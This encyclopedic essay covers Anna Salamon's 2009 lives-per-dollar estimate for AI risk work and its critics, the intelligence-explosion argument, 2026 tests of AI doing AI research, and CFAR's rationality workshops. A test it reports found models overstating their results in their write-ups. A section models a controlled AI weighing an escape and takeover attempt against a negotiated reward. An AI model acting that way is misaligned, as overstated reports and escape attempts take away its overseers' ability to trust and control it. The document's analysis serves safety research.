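# Anna Salamon on the intelligence explosion and on rationality training for AI risk

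## Anna Salamon and her 2009 estimate of what AI risk work is worth

Anna Salamon is a researcher and teacher who has worked on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence since the late 2000s. She began at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research charity renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) described her as a former NASA researcher. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills in workshops. MIRI now lists her as Director at MIRI and President of CFAR.

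The Institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of technology. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Institute founded the event in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and each year about 25 speakers appeared over two days. The fourth Summit took place at the 92nd Street Y in New York on October 3 and 4, 2009. Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 attendees and a weekend ticket price of $498. Salamon gave the first talk, on the intelligence explosion, and the last, titled "How Much It Matters to Know What Matters: A Back-of-the-Envelope Calculation".

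An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, quickly producing intelligence far beyond human level. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. In her closing talk, Salamon estimated that work to reduce existential risk from AI has an expected value of about eight lives per dollar. People were still arguing about this estimate four years later.

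### Roles, goals and rough estimates

Most of the talk was about decisions in general. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society, ran a sceptical live account of it. Salamon argued that people act largely from habit and culture, and from roles more than from goals. Her example was people who spend four years in medical school because the role of doctor seems important to them, without first doing basic research on what different careers pay. She said a little strategic thinking would get people much more of what they want. She returned to the theme in a 2010 post.

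The New Atlantis's writer objected that a role can itself be a goal, and wondered whether Salamon spoke at conferences because it maximised her income. The objection to her example is fair, since someone may want to be a doctor for reasons other than salary. But that person can still write down what the career is likely to offer and compare it with the alternatives, which is the habit Salamon recommended.

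Salamon's first principle was to write down an explicit estimate, even a poor one. Her second was not to trust it much, and to recalculate more carefully if the stakes looked high. J. Storrs Hall, an AI and nanotechnology researcher, discussed the talk in Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*. He called this approach "utility-based meta-decision theory", meaning a way of deciding how much time to spend thinking about what to think about.

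A guess that is probably wrong can still show where careful thought would be worthwhile. In an invented example, a donor plans to give $10,000 to a charity that will certainly save 10 lives. She thinks there is a 1% chance that a second charity would save 1,000 lives with the money, and a 99% chance that it would save none, so either gift has an expected value of 10 lives. If a day of research could settle the question, she would switch in the 1% case and otherwise keep to her plan, for an expected 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9 lives. The research would add 9.9 expected lives, almost as many as the donation would save without it.

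### The calculation

Salamon then applied the method to AI. She put the risk at 7%, which The New Atlantis took to mean a 7% chance of the world ending. She put the number of lives affected at about 7 billion, roughly the world population at the time. Her result was "per half day of time, something like 800 lives", and the same number for every $100 of funding. A slide behind her showed the same figures.

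The first step is a multiplication:

0.07 × 7,000,000,000 = 490,000,000 expected deaths

To get from expected deaths to lives per dollar, the calculation also needs a figure for how much of the risk a dollar removes. Salamon went through the intermediate steps quickly, but her inputs and her result together imply a value. What follows is a back-calculation, not her own working, and it assumes constant returns, meaning that the last dollar removes as much risk as the first:

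490,000,000 lives ÷ 8 lives per dollar = $61,250,000

On these figures, about $61 million would remove the whole risk from AI. Measured in time, it would take 612,500 half-days of work, or roughly 1,200 years at 250 working days a year, about what 60 people would do in two decades. Returns are rarely constant, because people tend to find the cheapest useful work first. If only the early dollars save eight lives each, removing the whole risk would cost more than $61 million.

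Eight lives per dollar is 12.5 cents per life. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, also published an optimistic estimate in 2009, when it expected the health charity VillageReach to save lives for under $1,000 each. GiveWell's 2021 figure for bed nets against malaria was about $5,000 per life, or 40,000 times Salamon's. For work on AI risk to do no better than bed nets, removing the 7% risk would have to cost 490 million × $5,000, or about $2.45 trillion.

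That comparison uses the figure of 7 billion from Salamon's closing talk, which counts only people already alive. Her opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, had mentioned humanity's potential descendants as well as the 6.7 billion people then living. Leaving out the descendants made her estimate cautious in that respect.

"Don't trust this calculation too much," Salamon told the audience, pointing to its many simplifications and estimated figures. Then she said that she had discussed the estimate with a lot of people and that "the bargain seems robust". In a soft takeoff, where AI improves gradually instead of in a sudden jump, the answer might fall by a factor of ten, but she thought it would still be an unprecedented amount of good for a little money or time. The two remarks are compatible, since a number can be badly wrong without changing the comparison it supports. But a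 soft takeoff changes only one assumption. A real test of robustness would have varied the shakiest input, the amount of risk that a dollar removes, by far more than a factor of ten.

Salamon concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks of the Singularity, and should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

### Objections and replies

The figure came up again in 2011, during an Institute fundraiser that offered to match up to $125,000 in donations. One reader of the appeal wrote that if the claim of eight lives per dollar was true, he would give his money to the Institute. Another answered that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a result like that is probably wrong.

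That answer rests on a Bayesian argument. Very few ways of spending money save eight lives per dollar, so the claim has a low prior probability and needs strong evidence, and a rough estimate is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that good charities typically save one life per $1,000, give or take a factor of 10, and that a calculation like Salamon's is accurate to within a factor of 100. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, combining them in the standard way gives a median of about 0.006 lives per dollar, or $166 per life. That is over a thousand times worse than her figure, though still better than the typical charity. If instead charities vary by a factor of 100 and the calculation is accurate to within a factor of 10, the median is 1.3 lives per dollar. So the disagreement is mostly about how widely opportunities to do good vary and how noisy such a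 calculation is.

Defenders of the figure answered the first of these questions by saying that a world in which small resources have very large effects is not so unlikely. One of them restated the number in a less startling form. Eight lives out of 7 billion is about a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction per dollar. At that rate, doubling the Institute's budget for a year would buy roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance, which the commenter did not find obviously crazy. This form is easier to judge, because people have some sense of what a small research group might achieve and almost none of what "eight lives per dollar" means. It also shows that the estimate is a judgement about one organisation's odds of success, for which there was little evidence either way.

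A sceptic in the same discussions doubted that money could do much, guessing that even unlimited funding would lower total existential risk by only about 1%. If that means one percentage point, the benefit is capped at 70 million lives in expectation, and at Salamon's rate, spending beyond $8.75 million would bring no further benefit. The sceptic was answering a commenter who had argued that there is no guarantee of a rigorous warning, and that refusing every uncertain action with huge stakes is guaranteed not to help. The sceptic replied that believing sketchy arguments with extreme conclusions is a bad general policy. The commenter's argument is a good reason to investigate further, as Salamon's second principle advised, but it gives much less support to her estimate.

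Other critics objected to the inputs. One called the calculation a travesty of a Fermi estimate, which multiplies rough guesses to get an order of magnitude, because in his view she had invented the numbers and they happened to favour her employer. On his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes a similar objection to donating to MIRI, that the probabilities in such arguments "are literally just made up". According to that critic, $1,000 might cut the odds of an AI catastrophe by a minuscule fraction or by one unimaginably smaller, and nobody can tell which. Salamon's figures imply that $1,000 cuts them by about one in a million, at least a billion times more than the larger of the critic's two examples. A gap that wide supports the complaint that the data hardly constrain the answer, but it does not show that leaving the guess unwritten would be better, since anyone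 deciding whether to donate relies on some such guess.

People also disputed what the figure measured. In September 2013 a critic's blog post attributed to Salamon an estimate of eight lives saved "per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI). Her defenders objected that she had valued work towards a good outcome from AI in general, and that MIRI pursued only one kind of that work. The objection is accurate but changes little, because few other groups worked on AI risk in 2009 and Salamon herself ended the talk by asking for money for the Institute.

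Hall's criticism was friendlier. He thought her conclusion "absolutely correct", though he took it to mean more effort on AI and on nanotechnology. His quibble was that she had left out the value of the AIs' own lives. He argued that people value humans above animals, and animals above plants, because of qualities such as sentience and understanding, which future AIs could have in at least equal measure. Counting those lives could raise or lower the total, because it increases the value of a future in which humans and AIs both flourish but reduces the net loss if AIs replace humanity and live well. Hall also concluded, as Salamon had not, that if humans decide as badly as the Institute's speakers said, machines that decide better should arrive as soon as possible. Salamon's opening talk contained an answer to this. She had argued that almost any powerful AI would destroy what people care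 about unless its designers had deliberately given it the right goals.

### Karnofsky and Thorstad on estimates of this kind

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, made the most detailed outside criticism of the Institute in these years. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) rejected the argument that, given the stakes, "even an infinitesimal chance" of the Institute being right would justify a donation. He noted that the Institute's prominent representatives seemed to reject this argument too. Salamon's estimate differs somewhat from it because a 7% risk is far from infinitesimal, although one dollar would remove only a tiny share of that risk.

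Karnofsky's other points weaken her estimate more, because they concern whether the Institute's work would reduce the risk or increase it. He thought the Institute's arguments would make an AI catastrophe more likely if people accepted them. Even if the Institute built an AI with goals it believed safe, after 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the reasoning, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He also thought the Institute had several traits he associated with ineffective organisations, and that withholding money from it was probably better for its mission at that point than giving it.

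If a dollar has a 55% chance of saving eight lives and a 45% chance of causing eight deaths, its expected value is 0.8 lives saved, a tenth of the original figure. At even odds, it is zero. Assuming a smaller effect doesn't account for this possibility of harm. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that he generally found the complaints either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky considered reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy, but he objected to the Institute as a recipient and to its arguments.

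David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that leading calculations inflate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. He criticizes, among others, a well-known calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom reasoned that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years, then cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million.

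Thorstad replies that this treats the risk over the whole billion years as a single quantity that people today can adjust. Humanity has to survive every one of ten million centuries. To have even a 10^-8 chance of doing so, it would need to hold the risk below about two in a million per century. Many of the writers who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so even a tiny reduction in the total risk would require an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

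His next correction concerns background risk, the danger from everything other than the threat under study. If humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive about (1 − r)/r more centuries: 99 of them if r is 1%, but only four if r is 20%. Thorstad applies this to a model of a $250 billion programme that cuts biological risk, b, by a hundredth of its size. With 10 billion people alive at any time, the programme adds

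10^12 × 0.01b ÷ [r(r − 0.01b)]

expected years of life. Take b as 1% per century. If there are no other dangers, so that r is also 1%, the formula gives a cost of about 25 cents per year of life. If r is 20%, the cost is about $100, which is roughly what Thorstad takes the best global health charities to achieve. And if the programme lowers risk only in the near future, as he thinks more realistic, the cost at 20% goes up about fivefold again. His third correction is for changes in population, which such models usually hold fixed.

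Most of this doesn't apply to Salamon's estimate, because she counted only people already alive. If other catastrophes had a 10% chance of killing everyone before AI could, the value she estimated would fall by about a tenth, not by a factor of hundreds. Thorstad also cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that early work on detecting asteroids saved future lives at an expected 14 cents each. Salamon had reached a similar figure, 12.5 cents, from the present population alone. Her result therefore depends almost entirely on the 7% and on how easily money can reduce it.

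A more technical complaint of Thorstad's does apply to her method. Multiplying separate best guesses gives the right expected value only if the quantities do not vary together, and in this subject they often do. AI may be most dangerous in the worlds where the danger is hardest to reduce. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the first, the risk is 13% and a million dollars removes 0.2% of it; in the second, the risk is 1% and a million dollars removes 3% of it. The average risk is 7% and the average share removed is 1.6%, close to what Salamon's figures imply. Multiplying these averages gives a reduction of 0.11 percentage points, but calculating the reduction in each case and then averaging gives 0.028, a quarter as much.

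### Salamon's revision

Salamon publicly changed her view. The blog post of September 22, 2013 set off an online argument about whether it had quoted her fairly, and Muehlhauser joined in. He thought quoting the number alone left out important context, above all her warning not to trust it. He also said he definitely disagreed with her remark about robustness, and that the estimate was nowhere near that solid. Such overconfidence was common among people comparing charities at the time. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, had said in 2009 that $200 could save a life, which turned out to be far too low.

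Salamon replied that she agreed with Muehlhauser. Her comment followed the blog post, so it dates from late September 2013 at the earliest, about four years after the talk. She wrote that the issue now seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009. Her estimate of what a donation could do about AI risk was "lower (though still high)", and she would no longer say that a particular calculation was robust. She gave no new figure. Reducing her 2009 estimate a hundredfold would have raised the cost to $12.50 per life, still 1/400 of GiveWell's later figure for bed nets, so her wording is consistent with a very large correction.

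## The argument for an intelligence explosion, from the 2009 talk to the 2012 chapter

Salamon's estimate of what AI risk work is worth started from a 7% risk. She had explained why she worried about AI in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, the talk that opened the 2009 Summit. She made four claims: intelligence can radically transform the world; an intelligence explosion may be sudden; an uncontrolled one would kill people and destroy practically everything they care about; and a controlled one could save them.

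Salamon looked for features that almost any powerful AI would have, because nobody knew what kind of AI people would build. She did not rely on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, or on any forecast of when AI would arrive.

To support the first claim, Salamon compared intelligence to a lever. An agent with little physical strength can find indirect routes to its goals, and an AI that could only put words on a screen might persuade people to act for it. She also doubted that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, because evolution made them just clever enough for culture, and culture then changed too fast for evolution to make them much smarter.

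The explosion might be sudden because software is easy to copy and edit. The first digital mind would be hard to build, but it could then simply be copied. The number of copies would depend on hardware. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would have few copies, while one that ran on an ordinary computer could soon have billions. Developers could also test changes in minutes, and each improvement would help with the next.

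Salamon then considered two reasons for hoping that a powerful AI would leave people alone. It might value them as trading partners, but it could design better partners out of the same matter. It might ignore them as people ignore ants, but people leave less and less of nature alone as their abilities grow. She found hope in design instead, because AI designers would only need one mind whose behaviour they could predict, just as someone who builds a bridge doesn't have to predict every possible bridge.

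These claims say what could happen, and no probability follows from them. The 7% was a separate judgement.

Salamon and Bostrom put the argument in writing in a 2011 extended abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion*, and added some history. In early prehistory, humanity took about a million years to add enough output to support another million people at subsistence level. After the invention of farming it took two centuries, and the modern world economy adds that much every ninety minutes. They concluded only that innovation won't necessarily continue at today's pace, but they also thought that comparatively few scenarios lacked a fairly rapid transition.

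### Human-level AI before 2100

Muehlhauser replaced Bostrom as co-author of the full version, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". It appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The chapter defends three claims: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; if it arrives, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow; and the result could be disastrous or enormously beneficial, depending on whether people control it.

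Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals across many kinds of environment, divided by the resources it uses. If two programs do equally well, one that needs half the computing time of the other is more intelligent. They define human-level AI as a system that matches or exceeds human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest. IBM's Watson, which had beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, doesn't qualify, because it could do little else. The domains of interest include AI research, so any system that meets the definition can already do the work on which an intelligence explosion depends.

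The chapter gives no date for the arrival of AI. Experts have a poor record of predicting AI. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Muehlhauser and Salamon take this record as a reason to be very uncertain about how soon or how late AI will arrive, including about the claim that it will not arrive this century.

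They list four things that could slow progress: the end of Moore's law, a shortage of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and a decision not to build AI. Progress could speed up because of more hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets, advances in neuroscience, a growing scientific workforce, and the rewards for building AI first. Their example of better algorithms comes from chess. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Six years later the program Deep Junior needed a hundredth as many to play at that level.

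### From human-level to superhuman AI

The next step rests on seven advantages that a digital mind would have over a biological one:

- It could use more computing resources. The skull and the body's energy supply limit a brain to around 100 billion neurons, while a digital mind could fill a warehouse.
- It could communicate faster internally. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and software can move to faster hardware.
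- It could carry out long chains of steps quickly. Neurons fire so slowly that the brain cannot rapidly do anything requiring more than about 100 steps in sequence.
- It could copy itself, with its skills, onto any available hardware.
- Its developers, or the AI itself, could edit it and test the changes.
- Its copies could share one goal, avoiding many of the conflicts that divide human organisations.
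- It could reason with fewer of the biases that psychologists find in people.

Once an AI is better than its programmers at designing AI, each improvement to it also makes it better at designing further improvements. Muehlhauser and Salamon note that "self-improvement" is a loose term, since a group of AIs could instead design their successors. They leave open how fast this would happen and whether one AI or many would prevail, a more cautious position than that of the 2011 abstract.

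Copying and speed would have large effects even if no AI ever improved itself. A hypothetical company with hardware for 10,000 copies of a human-level researcher, each running at ten times human speed, would have the equivalent of 100,000 researchers on the first day. These researchers would produce *vastly* superhuman AI only if their work also kept yielding large improvements. The chapter's second claim depends mostly on that premise, which has the least direct support.

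### Goals and resources

Intelligence does not necessarily make an AI's goals humane. Muehlhauser and Salamon, following Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, argue that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent and acquires more computers. It may then destroy people incidentally, by using the resources they need.

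Giving an AI better goals is difficult because human values are complicated and many designs have no clear place to specify a goal. The chapter therefore recommends "differential intellectual progress", which means advancing AI safety faster than AI capabilities. On this view, the first superhuman AI has to be safe because there may be no second chance. Whether there is one depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If it improves over decades, people can notice an error in one system and correct it in the next.

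### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson wrote a short reply, which Eden and colleagues printed after the chapter. He thought the chapter's concerns had little to do with AI. He argued that human power has grown at an accelerating rate, and that values change faster when power grows faster. In his view, people therefore increasingly share their lifetimes with younger generations who are more powerful and want different things, and it matters little whether those descendants are machines.

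Hanson called the chapter's remedy "value totalitarianism", by analogy with rulers who give up economic growth to keep political control. He doubted it was feasible. It would work only if AI with a transparent design were both early and efficient. Either every team would also have to choose good values, or the first successful team would have to choose them and then stop all the others. He was wary of the concentration of power this would require, but he accepted the approach as one option.

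A later online discussion, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*, contains the best answers to the first part of Hanson's reply. One could also call a computer virus a descendant, but nobody would conclude that it deserves a child's freedom. Whoever builds an AI shapes its values, intentionally or not, so building a dangerous AI respects its independence no more than building a safe one does. Human generations disagree about religion or war, but those differences are small compared with the difference between humans and an AI that would turn the Earth and its inhabitants into computing hardware. Hanson's analogy works only if AI values turn out to be fairly close to human ones, which is a factual question.

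His doubts about feasibility have held up better. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that developers train but only partly understand, and several companies are competing to build them, so neither of Hanson's conditions holds.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. He mainly criticizes Bostrom's later work and the philosopher David Chalmers. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt. The chapter contains no model like Bostrom's, but it does predict a rapid series of improvements.

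One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies won more than forty US approvals per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and by the 2000s they won fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. He adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems and not in whoever works on them.

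The best answer is that research effort might grow faster than the problems get harder. In a standard model, the growth rate of software, g, depends on research effort R and on the level of technology A already reached:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, better software means more research effort. In the simplest case, R is proportional to A, so g is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1.

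Let λ be 1 and suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months, and A would reach infinity about 41 months from the start, though physical limits would stop it first. If r is 0.5, the next two doublings take 24 and 48 months, and there is no explosion. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the returns to software research may be high enough for runaway growth, but the evidence is not conclusive. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, likewise think the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and call for experiments.

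Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole runs only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds this to the model by including tasks that only humans can do. Research capacity then grows no faster than effective computing power, and no faster than the human bottleneck eases as fewer tasks need people. An explosion is still possible, but the condition for it is harder to meet.

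He also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. This is a strong objection to endless growth in hardware, and the chapter listed the end of Moore's law as something that could slow progress. It is a weaker objection to the possibility of gains from better software, or of an AI that far exceeds humans and then stops improving.

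His last reason is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one. Linear gains in rating were enough to take chess programs from below the human champion to far above.

Thorstad's objections make a takeoff within days or months look much less likely. They count less against the chapter's weaker claim that AI could outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion. He replies that arguments for catastrophe without explosive growth need more support, because slower progress gives rivals time to compete and humanity time to react. That is a serious problem for the chapter's warning that there would be no second chance.

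### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Recent progress supports the chapter's emphasis on algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold each year. The chapter's chess example works out to a factor of about 2.2 a year. A sixfold annual gain makes it hard to believe Thorstad's suggestion that algorithms might already be close to the best achievable.

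But people did most of the research behind those gains. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and if experiments have to wait for it, a million copies of an AI researcher would achieve much less than a million times what one copy could.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether AI can do the research itself. They asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. This was an early test of one technique, but the feedback loop requires AI to invent such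 methods.

Two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* support the same conclusion. AI agents did the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected the results. Agents do better where success is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each, a way to look for the bottlenecks Thorstad described.

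These results may date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI speeds up research inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check the redacted evidence.

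Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. This forecast shows how much could follow from a weaker premise than the chapter's, though it doesn't confirm the chapter. Even the process Thorstad describes, which runs only ten times faster, would fit a century of work into a decade. Forethought expects such a period to bring new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. None of these requires an AI with hostile or careless goals, the danger Muehlhauser and Salamon concentrated on.

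The evidence strengthens the case for human-level AI before 2100 and shows that algorithms had much room to improve. It counts against the idea that the public models of 2026 could already sustain the feedback loop alone. It remains untested whether fully automated research would accelerate or run into diminishing returns, and the evidence does not show which goals a vastly superhuman AI would have.

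The chapter's main recommendation now has a close counterpart in the industry. Kaplan says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies set common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text. The companies would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using text prediction as a measure, but he wants to work on shared measures and to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

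### Trading with a risk-averse AI

The chapter treats the pursuit of resources as dangerous in almost any powerful AI. In her talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon considered how strong that pursuit would be. She said the work was joint with the researcher Carl Shulman and mostly his.

She imagined an AI with unwanted goals that is still under human control. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that people will catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it receives a smaller reward. Counting shutdown as worth zero, the AI should cooperate when

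value of the reward > 0.8 × value of everything

An AI that values resources in direct proportion to their amount would refuse anything less than 80% of the universe, but one that values each additional unit less might accept a much smaller share. Salamon's example of such an AI was one that wants copies of a particular genome, but only up to some number.

Suppose the universe has room for 10^30 copies and people offer the AI a trillionth of it, enough for 10^18. If n is 10^15, the reward satisfies the AI completely and is worth 10^15 copies, while escape is worth 0.8 × 10^15, so the AI cooperates. If n is 10^30, the reward is worth 10^18 and escape is worth 0.8 × 10^30, so the AI tries to escape.

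Salamon thought many goals might have diminishing returns of this kind, which would make the drive for resources weaker than it first appears. Both sides could then gain from a bargain, just as two people might each prefer half the universe to a coin toss for all of it. She offered the idea as an extra safety measure in case an AI's designers got its goals wrong, but said it was not something to count on.

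One limit Salamon named was that people might break the deal on purpose, or their society might be too unstable to honour it. In the example with n at 10^15, the AI should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of receiving the reward is above 80%. She noted that people can make small promises more credible, especially ones they can keep quickly. But an AI that is 90% sure of its reward would still gain by seizing enough control to become 99% sure, so even easily satisfied goals would not remove every motive to seek power.

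Her other limit was the AI's strength. People have little to fear from a very weak AI, and they can bargain with one that is less likely to escape than they are to keep their word. A much stronger AI has no reason to trade. If it had a 99% chance of escape, people would have to be more than 99% likely to keep their word for the same offer to work, and an AI that had been through an intelligence explosion would probably have an even better chance of escape.

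## How the Center for Applied Rationality tried to bring people into AI safety

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted AI safety to advance faster than AI capabilities, which required people to work on it. Salamon recalls in *What's going on at CFAR?* that when she joined the field in 2008, perhaps twenty people worked on AI risk, and their hours added up to about five full-time jobs. One more full-time researcher would have increased the effort by about a fifth.

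Salamon recruited people in person. In 2008 Katja Grace, who now studies AI risk, spent her first day in America with Salamon, a stranger who had agreed to look after her for a couple of days. Salamon explained AI risk and thought Grace should stop what she was doing and work on it. Grace wasn't convinced, but said she would think about it. She told this story in 2023 at the start of a talk on how likely AI is to ruin humanity's future, which she presented as an update on her thoughts.

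### The visiting fellows programme

In the summer of 2009, 15 readers of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, gathered in a house in Santa Clara, California, to work on existential risk under the Singularity Institute (SIAI). Late that year, Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) opened the programme to applicants at any time, and it was still accepting them in March 2010. The Institute covered room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but paid no stipend. Projects included papers on decision theory and on how quickly AI might improve, popular writing and videos about AI risk, and a website that let visitors enter probabilities for future events and calculated what those probabilities implied.

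Salamon wanted capable people who seriously aspired to rationality and were passionate about reducing existential risk. She knew of brilliant people who had never contacted the Institute because they doubted they were good enough, and she urged such readers to write anyway and let the Institute decide. Several commenters said this described them. Some blamed an old document by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, for making them think the Institute needed only donors and exceptionally brilliant programmers.

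One participant, a Swedish software developer, spent five weeks there in the summer of 2009, helping with the Summit's website and the forecasting project. He came back that winter and looked for a programming job nearby, partly so he could donate. Another, a former summer intern, later returned as a volunteer and worked on academic papers. Both accounts come from people who liked the programme enough to return, so they don't show how many of the others kept working on AI risk.

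When an 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked which skills would be most useful to the Institute, Salamon put rationality first. She wrote that people who want to reduce existential risk need to weigh evidence fairly, even on confusing and emotional subjects, and to act on abstract conclusions. She warned that acting on such conclusions helps only people who have reached them carefully and that it can make a poor thinker's actions worse, a concern that later shaped CFAR.

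### CFAR's founding and its workshops

CFAR lists four founders: Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch. Salamon took up the work at the suggestion of Yudkowsky, who wanted it partly because, as he wrote, he knew of no good way to increase the Institute's funding or its number of core researchers without rationalists. His backup plans in case CFAR failed were mostly to try founding something like it again.

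In public, CFAR described a broader purpose. *Why CFAR?*, a fundraising post from December 2013, said that CFAR's long-term goal was to produce people able and willing to deal with the world's biggest difficulties, "whatever the important problems turn out to be". It hoped to build a community of people who get things done, form accurate beliefs when data are scarce, and want to improve the world. CFAR was cause neutral, meaning that it taught reasoning without favouring any one problem for students to work on. This could still serve AI safety, because if AI risk is as important as Salamon believed, people who reason well and want to do good should discover that for themselves, and some of them will be able to help.

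CFAR's standard workshop lasted about four days, and participants practised techniques on problems from their own lives. One technique, "Murphyjitsu", tests a plan before anyone carries it out:

1. Write down the plan and its deadline.
2. Imagine that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed, and notice how surprising that feels.
3. If it isn't very surprising, ask what most probably went wrong.
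4. Change the plan to prevent that failure.
5. Repeat until failure would come as a shock.

For example, a student plans to finish a research proposal in a month. She imagines that she has failed and isn't surprised, because her evenings are always full. So she reserves two mornings a week. She then imagines that the new plan has failed too, realises that her supervisor might be away, and arranges their meeting now.

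The exercise counters the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects take. A commenter on Salamon's *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016) argued that experts often fail to apply what they know, and gave the example of Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who helped discover this fallacy. Kahneman's team expected to finish writing a school course on judgement in about two years. Then its curriculum expert remembered that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that none had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on and took eight more years. Another commenter said that, by the same reasoning, people who teach rationality may fail to make anyone more rational.

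In "double crux", a technique for disagreements, each person looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the original question if it turned out to be wrong. The two then look for a crux they share and investigate that instead. Suppose Alice thinks a student should go into AI safety now and Ben disagrees. Alice expects human-level AI within 50 years, Ben expects it later, and each would change their mind about the student if they were wrong about the timing. They can then compare their evidence about timing instead of arguing about the student's career.

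Readers of *Why CFAR?* questioned whether the training worked. Some pointed out that few of the staff had the outstanding careers that the training was supposed to make possible. Another thought CFAR was valuable less for its existing classes than for the chance that it would develop training that improved life outcomes or forecasting accuracy in randomised trials.

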